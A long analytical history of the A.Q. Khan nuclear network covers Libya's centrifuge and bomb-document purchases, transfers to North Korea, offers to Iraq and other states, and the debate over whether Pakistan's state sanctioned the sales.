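By October 2000, more than three years after the first deliveries, Libyan technicians had successfully tested a single L-1 centrifuge. They then began installing three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. In April 2002, before any cascade was complete, the government had the equipment moved to another site for security reasons. The IAEA's May 2004 report lists two successful high-speed tests later in 2002. Inspectors also found the remains of rotors that had crashed. Libya said it had put no uranium in any of the machines, and the agency's findings were consistent with this.

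The three cascades needed 92 centrifuges, and Libya had only 20 complete ones. It could have filled the smallest cascade, but it needed more rotors and magnets to fill all three. The network was apparently trying to supply these parts, since the IAEA learned in June 2004 that some shipments from a foreign supplier had contained L-1 rotor cylinders.

Libya received large numbers of L-2 components but again lacked the crucial rotor tubes and bellows, which Iran had also found too hard to make for this model. A P-2 rotor has a single bellows in the middle, and this bellows is thinner than those in a P-1 and harder to make. The parts that did arrive were easier to make, and inspectors found them still in their crates in January 2004.

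Libya gave inspectors two compact disks with full sets of drawings for both centrifuge models, along with manuals for assembly and testing. It had also sent people abroad to learn welding, gas handling, quality control, heat treatment and computer-controlled machining. But Libya told the agency that nobody had given its staff practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge. The network had offered to provide this know-how later, as technical help with the finished plant.

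*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) traces the failure to the weakness of the Libyan state. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most government institutions in the 1970s, and the country educated too few scientists and engineers. Those it had often skipped work, and the regime could hardly fire them because it had no replacements. It hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977. Expensive laboratory equipment broke and nobody could repair it. Staff left other equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it.

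This explains the decade of failure before 1992 very well, and probably the slow progress with the L-1s. It explains less about the L-2s, because even a capable staff could not have assembled machines without rotors, and the crates had been arriving for only about a year when the program ended.

### What Libya paid

American officials said in March 2004 that Libya had paid the network at least $100 million, according to Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* gives the same figure for ten years of sales, including the warhead designs. George Tenet, CIA director at the time, later wrote that the agency believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million, according to *AQ Khan Redux* from RUSI, a British defense institute. All three figures seem to come from the American government, so they are probably not independent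 estimates. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the 2008 report does not include the sums.

A rough comparison with Iran casts some doubt on RUSI's view that Khan's prices were high. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million in cash for two containers of centrifuge parts. If those containers held the parts for 500 machines, Iran paid about $6,000 for each. At that rate 10,000 machines would have cost $60 million, and Libya was buying a better model, along with a workshop, supporting equipment and a bomb design. So $100 million was not obviously too much for everything Libya had ordered, though it was a lot for what Libya received, which included no complete L-2 beyond the two samples.

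### The bomb documents

In late 2001 or early 2002 the network gave Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reported that Libya later handed them over in two white plastic bags from Good Looks Tailor, a clothing shop in Islamabad. One bag held drawings and the other held instructions. Many of the papers were photocopies several generations removed from the originals. The main documents were in English, and the supporting papers included some Chinese text. The design was the 1966 Chinese one. Diplomats and experts said in the Mail & Guardian's *Following the paper trail of a nuclear warhead* (2004) that Pakistan seems never to have used it in its own weapons.

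The papers described an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a sphere of fissile material until it starts a chain reaction. They gave practical details, down to how tightly to turn the bolts and which glue to use. Albright and Hinderstein write that the drawings covered 95% to 97% of the design, and that Libya could have made most of the components with high confidence that they would work. It would have had to return to the supplier for the missing parts or develop and test them itself.

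Investigators disagreed about why the set was incomplete. Some thought the missing papers had been lost, or that the network was holding them back until Libya paid more. Others thought the network had added the design as a bonus because Libya was spending heavily on enrichment. Libyan scientists said they had not studied the papers seriously and did not know that any were missing.

The IAEA found this surprising in May 2004, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. Its inspectors later visited military workshops, universities and missile plants, and by 2008 they had found no sign of weapons work and concluded that Libya could not make the components. A plausible reason Libya set the papers aside is that it had no HEU to put in a bomb and the weapon was too large for its Scud missiles. The agency could not rule out that Libya had received other documents, or received them in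 electronic form, and said it was practically impossible to prove either way.

### What more time might have changed

A presidential commission found in *Case Study: Libya* (2005) that American intelligence analysts assessing Libya had often confused buying equipment with being able to use it. In 1999 the analysts estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015, and in 2001, after learning of the new deliveries, they moved the date to 2007. In a later estimate, which drew on what inspectors had seen in Libya, they called the 2007 date unrealistic.

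Some senior Libyans were nearly as optimistic. In interviews that Braut-Hegghammer describes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the nuclear program both said Libya had been five years from the threshold of a weapon when it stopped in 2003. She considers this clearly unrealistic. Both men had reason to exaggerate, since a program close to success made Libya's concession look larger. Other officials told her there had not been much of a program.

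Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have been producing significant amounts of HEU by the late 2000s if nobody had exposed the network. With more time, the network could well have supplied the missing parts, since it had found workshops for nearly everything else. Workshop 1001 would also have given Libya some means of replacing broken parts. The harder problem was that Libya had too few people who could judge what they were buying. The Libyans did not notice gaps in the bomb design and accepted a conversion plant that came without instructions. Iran's engineers, by contrast, knew enough to complain about bad parts and could make use of a much smaller purchase.

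The network never finished delivering Libya's enrichment plant, so Libya's experience does not prove that a state can never buy one ready to run. The purchases did help Libya. It had failed to produce a working centrifuge in a decade of work with a hired expert, but with the network's machines it had one within about three years. Iran, however, was still running its centrifuges well below the expected rate some 13 years after its second purchase. At that pace, counting from the 1997 deliveries, Libya would have reached the same stage around 2010, though its staff was weaker than Iran's.

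## What North Korea received, and the offers to other states

The IAEA could trace centrifuge parts in Iran and Libya because both governments eventually let inspectors swab the machines and question the staff. It has never inspected an enrichment plant in North Korea, which denied having one until 2009 and expelled the agency's inspectors that year. The evidence of what Khan sent there comes mainly from Pakistani officials, American intelligence and one short visit by American scientists in 2010.

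### A plutonium program that did not need Khan

North Korea was already working towards a plutonium bomb when it began dealing with Khan. A small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, produces plutonium in its fuel, and a plant on the same site extracts it. This program led to North Korea's dispute with inspectors in 1993. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea shut the reactor down and stored the spent fuel in return for a promise of two power reactors. When the agreement collapsed, it extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel and used it in its first nuclear test in October 2006.

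North Korea's first bomb did not depend on centrifuges, so Khan was not responsible for it. Enrichment gave the country a second source of bomb material.

### The machines and the training

Pervez Musharraf, the general who seized power in Pakistan in 1999, gave the fullest account of the transfers in *In the Line of Fire* (2006). He wrote that Khan transferred "nearly two dozen" P-1 and P-2 centrifuges to North Korea, along with a flow meter, special oils and coaching that included visits to secret centrifuge plants. A year earlier, according to AFP (2005), he had told The New York Times that the number was "probably a dozen".

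Musharraf described the sales as Khan's private business, and he had good reason to. But he had no obvious reason to invent them, because his government had spent years denying that anything nuclear had gone to North Korea. His account is therefore better evidence that the machines were sent than of who in Pakistan approved the sales. Khan reportedly confirmed the transfers in a written statement to Pakistani investigators. According to Breivik and Toft, he admitted supplying discarded centrifuges, drawings, technical data and some uranium hexafluoride.

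The two dozen centrifuges were useful as models to copy, as American officials said in 2005. Even if all of them were P-2s delivering 5 SWU a year each, they would have needed about 40 years to produce 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for a bomb.

The training may have mattered more. In early 1999 Musharraf, then army chief, received a report that North Korean nuclear experts had come to KRL posing as missile engineers and were getting secret briefings on centrifuges. He called Khan in for questioning, and Khan denied it. If the report was right, North Korean engineers saw a working plant and could question its operators, an opportunity Libya's technicians never had, though they had full sets of drawings.

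| Item | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Complete P-1 and P-2 centrifuges | Musharraf, and Khan's reported statement | Firm that some went; the number is uncertain |
| Drawings and technical data | Khan's reported statement and unnamed American officials | Probable |
| Training and visits to plants | Musharraf, partly from a 1999 intelligence report | Probable |
| Flow meter and special oils | Musharraf | Plausible, but from one source |
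| Uranium hexafluoride | Khan's reported statement | Uncertain in amount and type |
| Parts for about 2,000 P-1s | An unnamed American intelligence source | Weak |
| A bomb design | None published; Musharraf said in 2005 that investigators had not settled it | Open |

Most sources date the first transfers to 1997 or 1998. Pakistan's government has said they stopped in 2001, the year Musharraf removed Khan from KRL, but Laufer writes that they are believed to have continued until 2003.

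### What American intelligence knew

In 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough HEU for two or more weapons a year. That would take roughly 9,600 SWU, or about 1,900 P-2 centrifuges, so the agency evidently thought North Korea had gone well beyond a few samples. The original tip may have come from South Korean intelligence, through a defector.

That October the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. Kelly said afterwards that they had admitted to an enrichment program, but North Korea denied both the admission and the program. Its denial of the program was false, as North Korea later showed, but that does not establish whether its officials had admitted to it.

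The American government was cautious about the link to Pakistan. When it sanctioned KRL in the spring of 2003, it cited missile deals, and the State Department said it had too little evidence to impose sanctions for nuclear deals. Politics may also have influenced that decision. Musharraf wrote that wider sanctions would have been disastrous for Pakistan, and credited his relationship with President George W. Bush for limiting the sanctions to Khan's laboratory.

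Some physical evidence came from a seizure in April 2003, when German authorities had a ship bound for North Korea stopped in the Suez Canal and found metal tubes the size of a P-2's outer casing. Breivik and Toft call the tubes steel, while Laufer calls them aluminium. Aluminium is more likely, because the casings American visitors saw in North Korea seven years later were aluminium. The tubes came from Germany, so by then North Korea was trying to buy its own parts, as Pakistan had done in the 1970s.

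### Missiles for cash or for centrifuges

Khan's laboratory, KRL, also developed missiles, which gave him an official reason to deal with North Korea. Cooperation began in 1992, and North Korea helped KRL build the Ghauri, a ballistic missile adapted from the North Korean No Dong. Western officials have counted up to 13 visits by Khan to North Korea. The visits are weak evidence of nuclear sales, since the missile work could account for all of them.

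But the missile trade was good cover for other cargo. Musharraf recalled a tip that a chartered aircraft going to North Korea to collect missiles would carry something "irregular" for Khan. His men searched the plane and found nothing. He later heard that someone had warned Khan's people, who then left the cargo behind.

Many analysts think Pakistan gave North Korea centrifuge technology in exchange for the missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) describes the trade as a direct swap. The timing fits, because Pakistan nearly ran out of foreign currency in 1996, shortly before the suspected transfers began. In the summer of 2001, American satellites spotted missile parts being loaded onto a Pakistani cargo plane near Pyongyang. Intelligence services assumed that nuclear technology had gone to North Korea in return, but they had no hard evidence.

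Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had bought the missiles and the technology behind them for "hard cash". Khan, who disagreed with him about almost everything else, also described a cash payment. According to Fox News (2015), Khan said that after the 1999 Kargil conflict with India, the government tried to return missiles to North Korea to avoid paying for them, and that he persuaded the government to keep them and pay. But this may have been a separate purchase from the Ghauri deal. Christopher Clary, an analyst whom Breivik and Toft cite, doubted the usual version of the swap because Pakistan already had better missile technology from China by 1997. He thought Pakistan was more likely to have wanted North Korea's knowledge of extracting plutonium.

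Pakistan could have paid cash for the missiles while Khan sold centrifuges privately, using the same flights and contacts. After American officials raised their suspicions in 2000, Pakistani investigators found large sums in the personal accounts of several KRL scientists, and Pakistan did not deny that the money might have come from North Korea. This finding fits private sales better than a swap between governments. The two governments' payment records could show which occurred, but neither has published them.

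### What Hecker saw at Yongbyon

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took three visitors from Stanford University into a new building at Yongbyon. One of them, Siegfried Hecker, was a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and had visited the site three times before. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) wrote that he had expected a few small cascades. From an observation deck, he instead saw more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows and a control room that would have fit in a modern American plant.

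The chief process engineer answered questions reluctantly. He said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, and was making uranium enriched to 3.5% for a small power reactor under construction nearby. He denied that the machines were P-1s, said their rotors were made of an alloy containing iron, and implied that each had a single bellows. Both details match the P-2, as does the claimed output of 4 SWU per machine, about double that of a P-1. Hecker concluded that the machines were most likely P-2s.

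If the engineer's answers were true, North Korea had mastered the steel rotors and bellows that Iran had given up on and Libya never received. He said that every component had been made in North Korea. Hecker could not check this, and he got no concrete answers to his questions about bearings and rotor-making machines. He also could not confirm that the cascades were running, although he thought they were or soon would be.

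Hecker calculated that the hall could produce up to 40 kg of HEU a year, enough for one or two bombs, if the operators rearranged the cascades. He was more worried about a similar plant somewhere else, set up for HEU from the start. This one had gone undetected in the middle of a site under constant satellite surveillance. In February 2008 he had walked through the same building when it was a workshop for reactor fuel, so it could not have been the plant the CIA described in 2002. The engineers claimed to have filled it with working machines in about a year and a half, which would be remarkably quick for people who had not practiced elsewhere.

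Hecker believed that North Korea had begun work on enrichment in the 1970s or 1980s but had not pursued it intensively until it dealt with Khan. He also pointed to later purchases through Chinese companies, so it is unclear how far North Korea would have got without Pakistan.

The engineer told Hecker that North Korea made its own uranium hexafluoride, which it had never admitted before. This bears on the dispute over who supplied the gas that Libya received from the network in 2000 and 2001. American intelligence officials said it came from North Korea, which would make one of Khan's customers a supplier to another. They cited traces on the outside of a container that matched plutonium samples from Yongbyon. Critics replied that the traces showed only where the container had been, and that nobody had proved North Korea could make the gas. The engineer's statement weakens the second objection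 but not the first.

### North Korea's enrichment plants and warheads today

North Korea has expanded enrichment well beyond the hall that Hecker saw. In a report dated 28 August 2026, the IAEA identified a new two-storey building at Yongbyon as the site's second enrichment plant (The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026)). The agency matched photographs of a visit by Kim Jong-un with satellite images taken during construction. It also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun operating in January. By late October, workers had finished the exterior of an extension to the original Yongbyon plant (The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026)). A South Korean minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants every day (ABC News' *North Korea is expanding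 its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026)).

The new building at Yongbyon has room for up to 28 cascades. If each held as many centrifuges as the 2010 cascades did, with the same output per machine, the building would contain about 9,300 centrifuges with a total capacity of roughly 37,000 SWU a year. That is enough to produce about 190 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, or enough for seven or eight bombs. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because outsiders don't know the size of the new cascades or the output of their machines.

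*World nuclear forces*, part of the 2026 yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI, estimates that North Korea has about 60 assembled warheads and might have enough material for at least 90. President Trump gave a figure of 57 in August 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026*. The estimates of weapon material are much less certain. SIPRI estimates that North Korea had 330 to 1,860 kg of highly enriched uranium and about 40 kg of plutonium at the beginning of 2025.

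If each weapon uses five or six kilograms, as Hecker assumed, the plutonium would be enough for only seven or eight bombs. Most of the material in SIPRI's total must therefore be enriched uranium. The plutonium program continues, though. According to The Express Tribune, Grossi told reporters in Seoul that activity was increasing rapidly at the Yongbyon reactor and had also increased at the extraction plant.

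### The offer to Iraq

In 1995, inspectors in Iraq found a memo that described an offer from Khan in late 1990, a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to the memo, Khan would sell a bomb design, help Iraq enrich uranium and build the weapon, and guarantee supplies from Western Europe, which could pass through a company he owned in Dubai. An intermediary could meet the Iraqis in Greece. The Iraqis suspected an American trap and turned him down.

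The offer was probably real, although Pakistan and Iraq have both denied that the memo is authentic and the IAEA's investigation was inconclusive. The memo's contents closely match what Iran and Libya later disclosed. It mentions a bomb design, European suppliers and a front company in Dubai, which were all parts of Khan's business, and inspectors found it years before any of this was public. The date also fits, since Khan was negotiating with Libya at about the same time.

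Iraq needed Khan less than Libya did because European firms and individuals, most of them German, were already supplying parts and know-how for its centrifuges, which were adapted from Urenco designs. German intelligence concluded in 1991 that Iraq, and possibly Iran and North Korea, had also obtained information from Pakistan on melting and casting uranium. The casting instructions that Iran later showed inspectors support the suspicion about Iran, but no comparable document has confirmed it for Iraq or North Korea.

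### Was there a fourth customer?

Khan admitted selling to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In April 2004 John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said the network had more customers than he could discuss in public. He did not name them, and most later claims about them are rumour.

The reports about Syria are the most specific. Laufer records a suspicion that Khan met a senior Syrian official in Beirut in the mid-1990s and offered help with a centrifuge plant. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that the network had approached Syria and Egypt without making a sale. One claim at a 2006 congressional hearing was that the CIA had revealed a sale to Syria. An offer is plausible given Khan's approaches to other governments, but the published claims of a sale include no supporting evidence such as a drawing, a payment or a part.

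The evidence on Saudi Arabia is circumstantial. Several authors say it helped pay for Pakistan's bomb, and an Israeli analyst claimed that the two governments agreed in 2003 that Pakistan would station nuclear weapons on Saudi soil in exchange for oil. That deal would have been between states, and Khan may have had no part in it.

Other states are suspected largely because Khan travelled to them. He visited 18 countries in Asia and Africa between 1997 and 2003, and the Council on Foreign Relations lists Algeria, Indonesia, Malaysia and Myanmar among the suspected customers. A visit is poor evidence of a sale, because Khan also needed suppliers, transit points and perhaps uranium. Malaysia's only documented role was making parts for Libya.

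India would be the most surprising recipient. Musharraf suggested that its enrichment program might have grown out of the Dubai network and copied the Pakistani centrifuge. Outlook India's *The General Gets Specific* quotes an Indian source who dismissed this as a "commando's tactic of deception". The charge has some basis, since Albright and Rietz also found that members of the network had supplied India's program. Those members could have done so without Khan's knowledge, since several of them, by Musharraf's account, ran businesses on the side.

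## Khan alone, or the Pakistani state?

Since 2004 Pakistan's government has maintained that Khan sold nuclear technology for his own gain, without the knowledge of his civilian or military superiors. Many people in Washington and Delhi do not believe this. Clary (2004), in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, reports their argument that nobody could have run such a large operation for so long without the government's knowledge. A stronger version of the argument is that the sales were state policy and Khan merely carried them out.

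*Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a dossier on the network from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, takes a mixed view. Fitzpatrick (2007), who edited the dossier, describes Khan in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* as both a government representative and an independent businessman, "in varying degrees according to the circumstances." The state authorized and paid for his purchases for Pakistan's own program, while the sales to Libya were almost entirely private. The dossier also distinguishes between knowing about a sale and authorizing it. A general who heard of a shipment and did nothing was complicit, but that alone does not make the shipment government policy.

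### The confession and Khan's other versions

On 4 February 2004 Khan read a statement in English on Pakistani television. He said he had initiated the sales without authorization, and attributed them to errors of judgment made in good faith. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. Khan had also signed a 12-page confession, which Pakistan has never published.

The televised statement was part of a bargain. Pakistani leaders had considered putting Khan on trial, but an open trial might have exposed national secrets, and even a closed one would have been unpopular because the public regarded him as a hero. The government needed someone to take sole responsibility and Khan needed a pardon, so his statement is weak evidence that he acted alone.

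Eight weeks earlier, Khan had written the opposite in a letter to his wife. *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack, 2012) quotes the letter, dated 10 December 2003, the day a newspaper reported the arrest of senior managers at KRL. Khan wrote that one top general had asked him to send centrifuge drawings and components to Iran, and that another had accepted $3 million from North Korea through him and then told him to supply drawings and machines. This version also served Khan's interests, because he was telling his wife what to pass to sympathetic journalists if the government turned on him. But he admitted in the margin that he "must have got money" for the Iranian deal, about $1 million.

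Khan retracted the confession when Musharraf's power weakened. He said the military agency in charge of nuclear security had drafted it, and that he had agreed to read it only after adding the words about good faith. Later, he blamed the foreign members of the network for all the sales. Pollack observes that Khan had by then made nearly every possible claim about who was responsible. The timing of the sales and other people's accounts are better evidence, and that evidence differs from customer to customer.

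### Iran and General Beg

Iran first asked for sensitive technology through official channels. Zia's aides say he told his program managers to "play around" with the Iranians but give them nothing substantial, according to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009), an online repost of the IISS dossier's chapter on the sales. In 1987 the two countries' atomic energy commissions agreed on peaceful cooperation, including training for at least six Iranians. Bruno Tertrais, in *Khan's Nuclear Exports* (2008), thinks Zia probably approved a period of limited cooperation.

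The network made its first sale to Iran the same year. Corera (2006) writes in *Shopping for Bombs* that Khan was not at the meeting in Dubai and received less than a quarter of the money, and he thinks European businessmen largely drove the deal. If so, neither Khan nor the Pakistani state fully controlled it.

The strongest evidence of official involvement concerns General Mirza Aslam Beg, who was vice chief of the army from 1987 and its chief from August 1988 to August 1991. Beg wanted an alliance of Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan for what he called "strategic defiance" of the United States. Henry Rowen, then an assistant secretary of defense, said Beg told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if it did not get enough American support. The American ambassador, Robert Oakley, said Beg described an understanding with Tehran in 1991, under which Pakistan would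 trade nuclear help for oil and conventional weapons.

Beg called Rowen's account a lie, but Breivik and Toft write that he later admitted Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges and assured him they were too outdated to help Iran much in the short run. The known deliveries of used machines began in 1994, after Beg had retired, so it is unclear when Khan told him this. If Beg was still army chief at the time, he let a transfer go ahead that Iran has never disclosed.

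Other Pakistani leaders reportedly turned Iran down. Two former officials said that Iran's president, Hashemi Rafsanjani, asked Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto in 1989 to approve a nuclear weapons deal that Beg had initiated, and that she refused. Beg, however, says the Iranians approached her. Oakley said that after the 1991 understanding, Pakistan's president and its new prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, told Rafsanjani that Pakistan would not carry it out.

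Clary objects that the dates do not fit Beg's time as army chief, since the sales began under Zia and continued into the mid-1990s. Beg was vice chief in 1987, which weakens the objection about when the sales began but not the one about how long they continued. IISS found no evidence of a clear order, but concluded that Khan "probably had some signal, if not explicit permission" to cooperate with Iran. That seems about right. Beg apparently wanted to help Iran, and his attitude may have encouraged Khan, but the government as a whole never settled on such a policy.

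### North Korea and the missile deal

Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang in December 1993 and secured an agreement to acquire missile technology, so the missile trade was certainly state policy. It is much harder to establish whether centrifuges were part of the exchange. Hwang Jang Yop, a senior North Korean official who defected, said the two sides agreed in the summer of 1996 to trade missiles for enrichment technology. At least some of the nuclear goods probably flew on air force transport planes or on aircraft chartered from companies connected to the air force.

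The IISS chapter argues that Khan had no authority over national security decisions and would probably not have traded centrifuges without the army's approval, because the army had dominated nuclear oversight since 1977. Khan reportedly claimed that three successive army chiefs, including Musharraf, knew about the deals. Pakistani officers strongly deny this.

Pakistan says it paid $210 million for the whole missile package. IISS could not confirm the payment but thought Pakistan could have afforded it, since it was importing weapons worth $819 million around that time. Clary warns against reading much into Bhutto's trip, or into a reported visit by army chief Jehangir Karamat in 1997, because the two countries had plenty of ordinary arms business to discuss.

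Khan also had a private reason to please North Korea. KRL was competing with Pakistan's atomic energy commission to build a missile that could carry a nuclear weapon. Faster deliveries from North Korea would help Khan win, and he tested the Ghauri in 1998, a year before the commission's missile was ready. He might therefore have added centrifuges to a deal that the government believed it was paying for in cash. Corera still thinks Pakistani officials "had a pretty good idea" of the exchange, and IISS suspects that they at least knew of it and let it continue. Officials are more likely to have known in this case than in the other two, but no one has produced an order from them for the exchange.

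### Libya

The evidence for state policy is weakest in Libya's case. Gaddafi had helped finance Pakistan's nuclear program in the 1970s, but relations soured after Zia had Zulfikar Ali Bhutto hanged in 1979 and recovered only in 2000. Clary puts Libya's payments at $50 million to $100 million, while IISS cites the American figure of at least $100 million. Both doubt that a government would have taken such a risk for that sum, noting that Saudi Arabia reportedly paid China $3 billion for a few dozen missiles in the 1980s. Most of the Libyan work also took place after March 2001, when Khan no longer ran KRL and Pakistan was about to become a close American ally again. IISS adds that a government would hardly have let someone include a bomb design so casually.

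David Albright, a former IAEA inspector, told Pollack that Khan had to make the Libyan centrifuges overseas because people would have noticed the work at KRL. Khan would have had little need to hide the order from his colleagues if the government had approved it, though a government that wanted to deny involvement might also have preferred foreign workshops. The sale was probably private, but Libya's first complete machines were state property that came from Pakistan's own program while Khan still ran the laboratory.

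The network's other dealings do not look like state policy either. In 1990, Khan's representative offered a bomb to Iraq, even though Iran was already a customer and had fought a long war with Iraq that ended two years earlier. Pollack suspects that the network's unidentified fourth customer was India, whose centrifuges closely resemble the P-2. The evidence is circumstantial, but if Pollack is right, state policy cannot explain the sale, since no Pakistani government would have equipped India.

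### What Khan wanted

Pollack traces Khan's conduct to an "insatiable craving for respect and admiration". As a boy in India, Khan saw shopkeepers, teachers and doctors stand up when his father, a headmaster, passed through the bazaar. As an adult, he listed 63 gold medals on his website and paid for schools, public buildings and the restoration of a sultan's tomb. According to a summary that Pakistani intelligence gave to foreign governments, he donated some of the money from his first Iranian deal to his own social and educational projects. On this account, Khan sold secrets partly to finance his reputation as a patriot.

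Khan may also have told himself that the sales did little harm. In a 2004 statement to the Pakistani authorities, he wrote that he had never seriously believed the Iranians and Libyans could master the technology. He thought enrichment technology made no difference to North Korea because it already had plutonium weapons.

Corera gives more weight to Khan's resentment of Western countries that had the bomb and tried to deny it to Pakistan. He doubts that greed was the main motive, because Khan could have become very rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's own purchases. Khan told his interrogators that more nuclear states would "ease Western attention on Pakistan". IISS found this believable but was less convinced by his claim to have been helping the Muslim cause, since North Korea is not a Muslim country.

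Khan could have had all these motives at once, and none of them rules out official approval, since he could have been vain or resentful and still followed orders. Pollack's explanation fits Libya best, because Khan continued there after losing his laboratory and no plausible state interest has been found.

### A laboratory without auditors

Whoever approved the sales, Khan could make them only because almost nobody checked his work. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had set up a small office to solve problems for KRL and the atomic energy commission, but it regulated neither. Government auditors regularly examined the commission's accounts but not KRL's. Four agencies screened new staff throughout the nuclear establishment, but each organization vouched for its own top officials. Clary explains that Khan therefore vouched for himself and his closest deputies. KRL's security officers reported to Khan, and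 many were near retirement and hoping for another job.

Pakistan's main intelligence agency, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), had orders to protect the nuclear program from foreign spies, not to investigate its head. In 1989 the ISI's director told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan (no relation) that A.Q. Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai. The president warned A.Q. Khan to be careful and avoid the ISI. The president may have condoned the sales, or he may have thought the meetings were about smuggling parts into Pakistan and wanted to keep that secret.

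Later inquiries did not stop Khan either. Karamat ordered an audit of KRL in 1996, but political leaders soon dropped it. Sharif ordered another in 1998, and investigators produced hundreds of pages on Khan's assets, but he faced no serious consequences. Under Musharraf, the National Accountability Bureau found that Khan had $8 million in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. Musharraf declined to renew Khan's contract in March 2001 but gave him a senior advisory title, and Khan went on supplying Libya. By then the government had strong evidence of his corruption, though not yet of every sale.

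Rivalry between the laboratories made oversight worse. *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012) reports that Zia played Khan and the head of the atomic energy commission off against each other. Khan became more secretive, partly to keep his rivals from learning what he was doing. Scientists from the commission, who were the people most able to recognize a suspicious purchase, repeatedly warned the government about his finances and foreign dealings, but officials put the warnings down to jealousy and were inclined to ignore them.

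Between Zia's death in 1988 and Musharraf's coup in 1999, the president, the prime minister and the army chief competed for power, and civilian leaders had little say in nuclear matters. Khan could act largely on his own as long as he did not offend all three and kept delivering what the weapons program needed.

Foreign inspectors could not make up for these gaps, because Pakistan kept its centrifuge plants closed to them. Pakistani legislation did not close the gaps either, because an export control law that had circulated in draft since 2000 was still not in force when Khan confessed.

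### Does strategy explain the sales?

On the question of state policy, Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that governments give other states nuclear help for strategic reasons more than for money. He expects such help when the supplier and the recipient share an enemy, and when the supplier can resist pressure from a superpower. A government is less likely to help a state it could attack or threaten, because nuclear weapons would make that state harder to coerce. One of his main cases is France, which helped Israel between 1959 and 1965. Both countries opposed Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt, and France was able to ignore American objections.

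Kroenig also counts Pakistan's transfers from 1987 to 2002, but some fit the theory better than others. None of the three buyers regarded India, Pakistan's main enemy, as an enemy. The shared enemy would have to be the United States, which fits Beg's "strategic defiance" but not Zia or Musharraf, who both depended on American support. Pakistan was least exposed to American pressure between the aid cut-off of 1990 and September 2001. The second Iranian deal and the North Korean one fall in those years, but the first Iranian sale and most of the Libyan deliveries came when Pakistan had a great deal to lose. Iran is also a neighbor that Pakistan could threaten militarily, so under the theory Pakistan had a reason not to arm it.

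According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Kroenig defines sensitive nuclear assistance as state-sponsored transfers. Counting the Libyan sale as such assistance therefore assumes that the Pakistani state sponsored it, which is disputed. His theory may help explain why some generals were willing to let Khan deal with Iran or North Korea, but it does not show that they directed him.

### Whose promise was it?

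Who was responsible matters because the United States relied on assurances from Pakistan's leaders that the technology would stay in the country. If the sales were state policy, those leaders broke their word, and the threat of a heavy enough penalty might have deterred them. If Khan acted alone, the leaders could have been sincere and the centrifuges would still have left the country. If responsibility was shared, the reliability of an assurance depended on how much control the person giving it had over the army and the laboratory.

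Benazir Bhutto later said that during her first term, from 1988 to 1990, she had followed a policy of "no exports of nuclear technology". But when she asked to visit KRL, Beg refused, saying that briefings there were given on a "need to know basis". She therefore could not go into the laboratory to check any promise she made to Washington that Pakistan would export nothing.

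## How the network was found and what happened to the supplier

Foreign intelligence services could not easily get into Khan's laboratory either, but they learned of his first sale to Iran within about two years. In 1989 the CIA received reports that he was giving Iran centrifuge designs and parts, according to two former American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). American agencies took another ten years to agree on what the reports meant.

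### Why the first reports were discounted

Robert Einhorn, who read about the Iranian link when he joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in 1991, later explained why officials made little of it. They knew that Khan traveled a lot but assumed he was buying for Pakistan, as he had since the 1970s. They also thought his dealings with Iran had lapsed and that Iran was looking to Russia for nuclear supplies. Iran did turn to Russia for a power reactor, but in the same years the network made its second and larger sale to Iran.

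American departments also disagreed until about 1999 about whether Khan was personally helping Iran to enrich uranium, although intelligence from Pakistan and Iran had been accumulating since about 1988. The journalist Mark Hibbs reported this in a 2007 article quoted in *Khan?*, a blog post from the security think tank BASIC. Breivik and Toft cite Albright's view that American intelligence believed in the early 1990s that Pakistan had given Iran drawings and machine tools, but that it lacked the proof to win political support for acting. They add that General Beg's 1990 threat to share nuclear technology with Iran apparently never reached the Clinton administration.

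Such a sale was a known possibility. According to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*, Senator Glenn had warned publicly in the 1980s that Pakistani weapons technology would reach the Middle East, particularly Iran.

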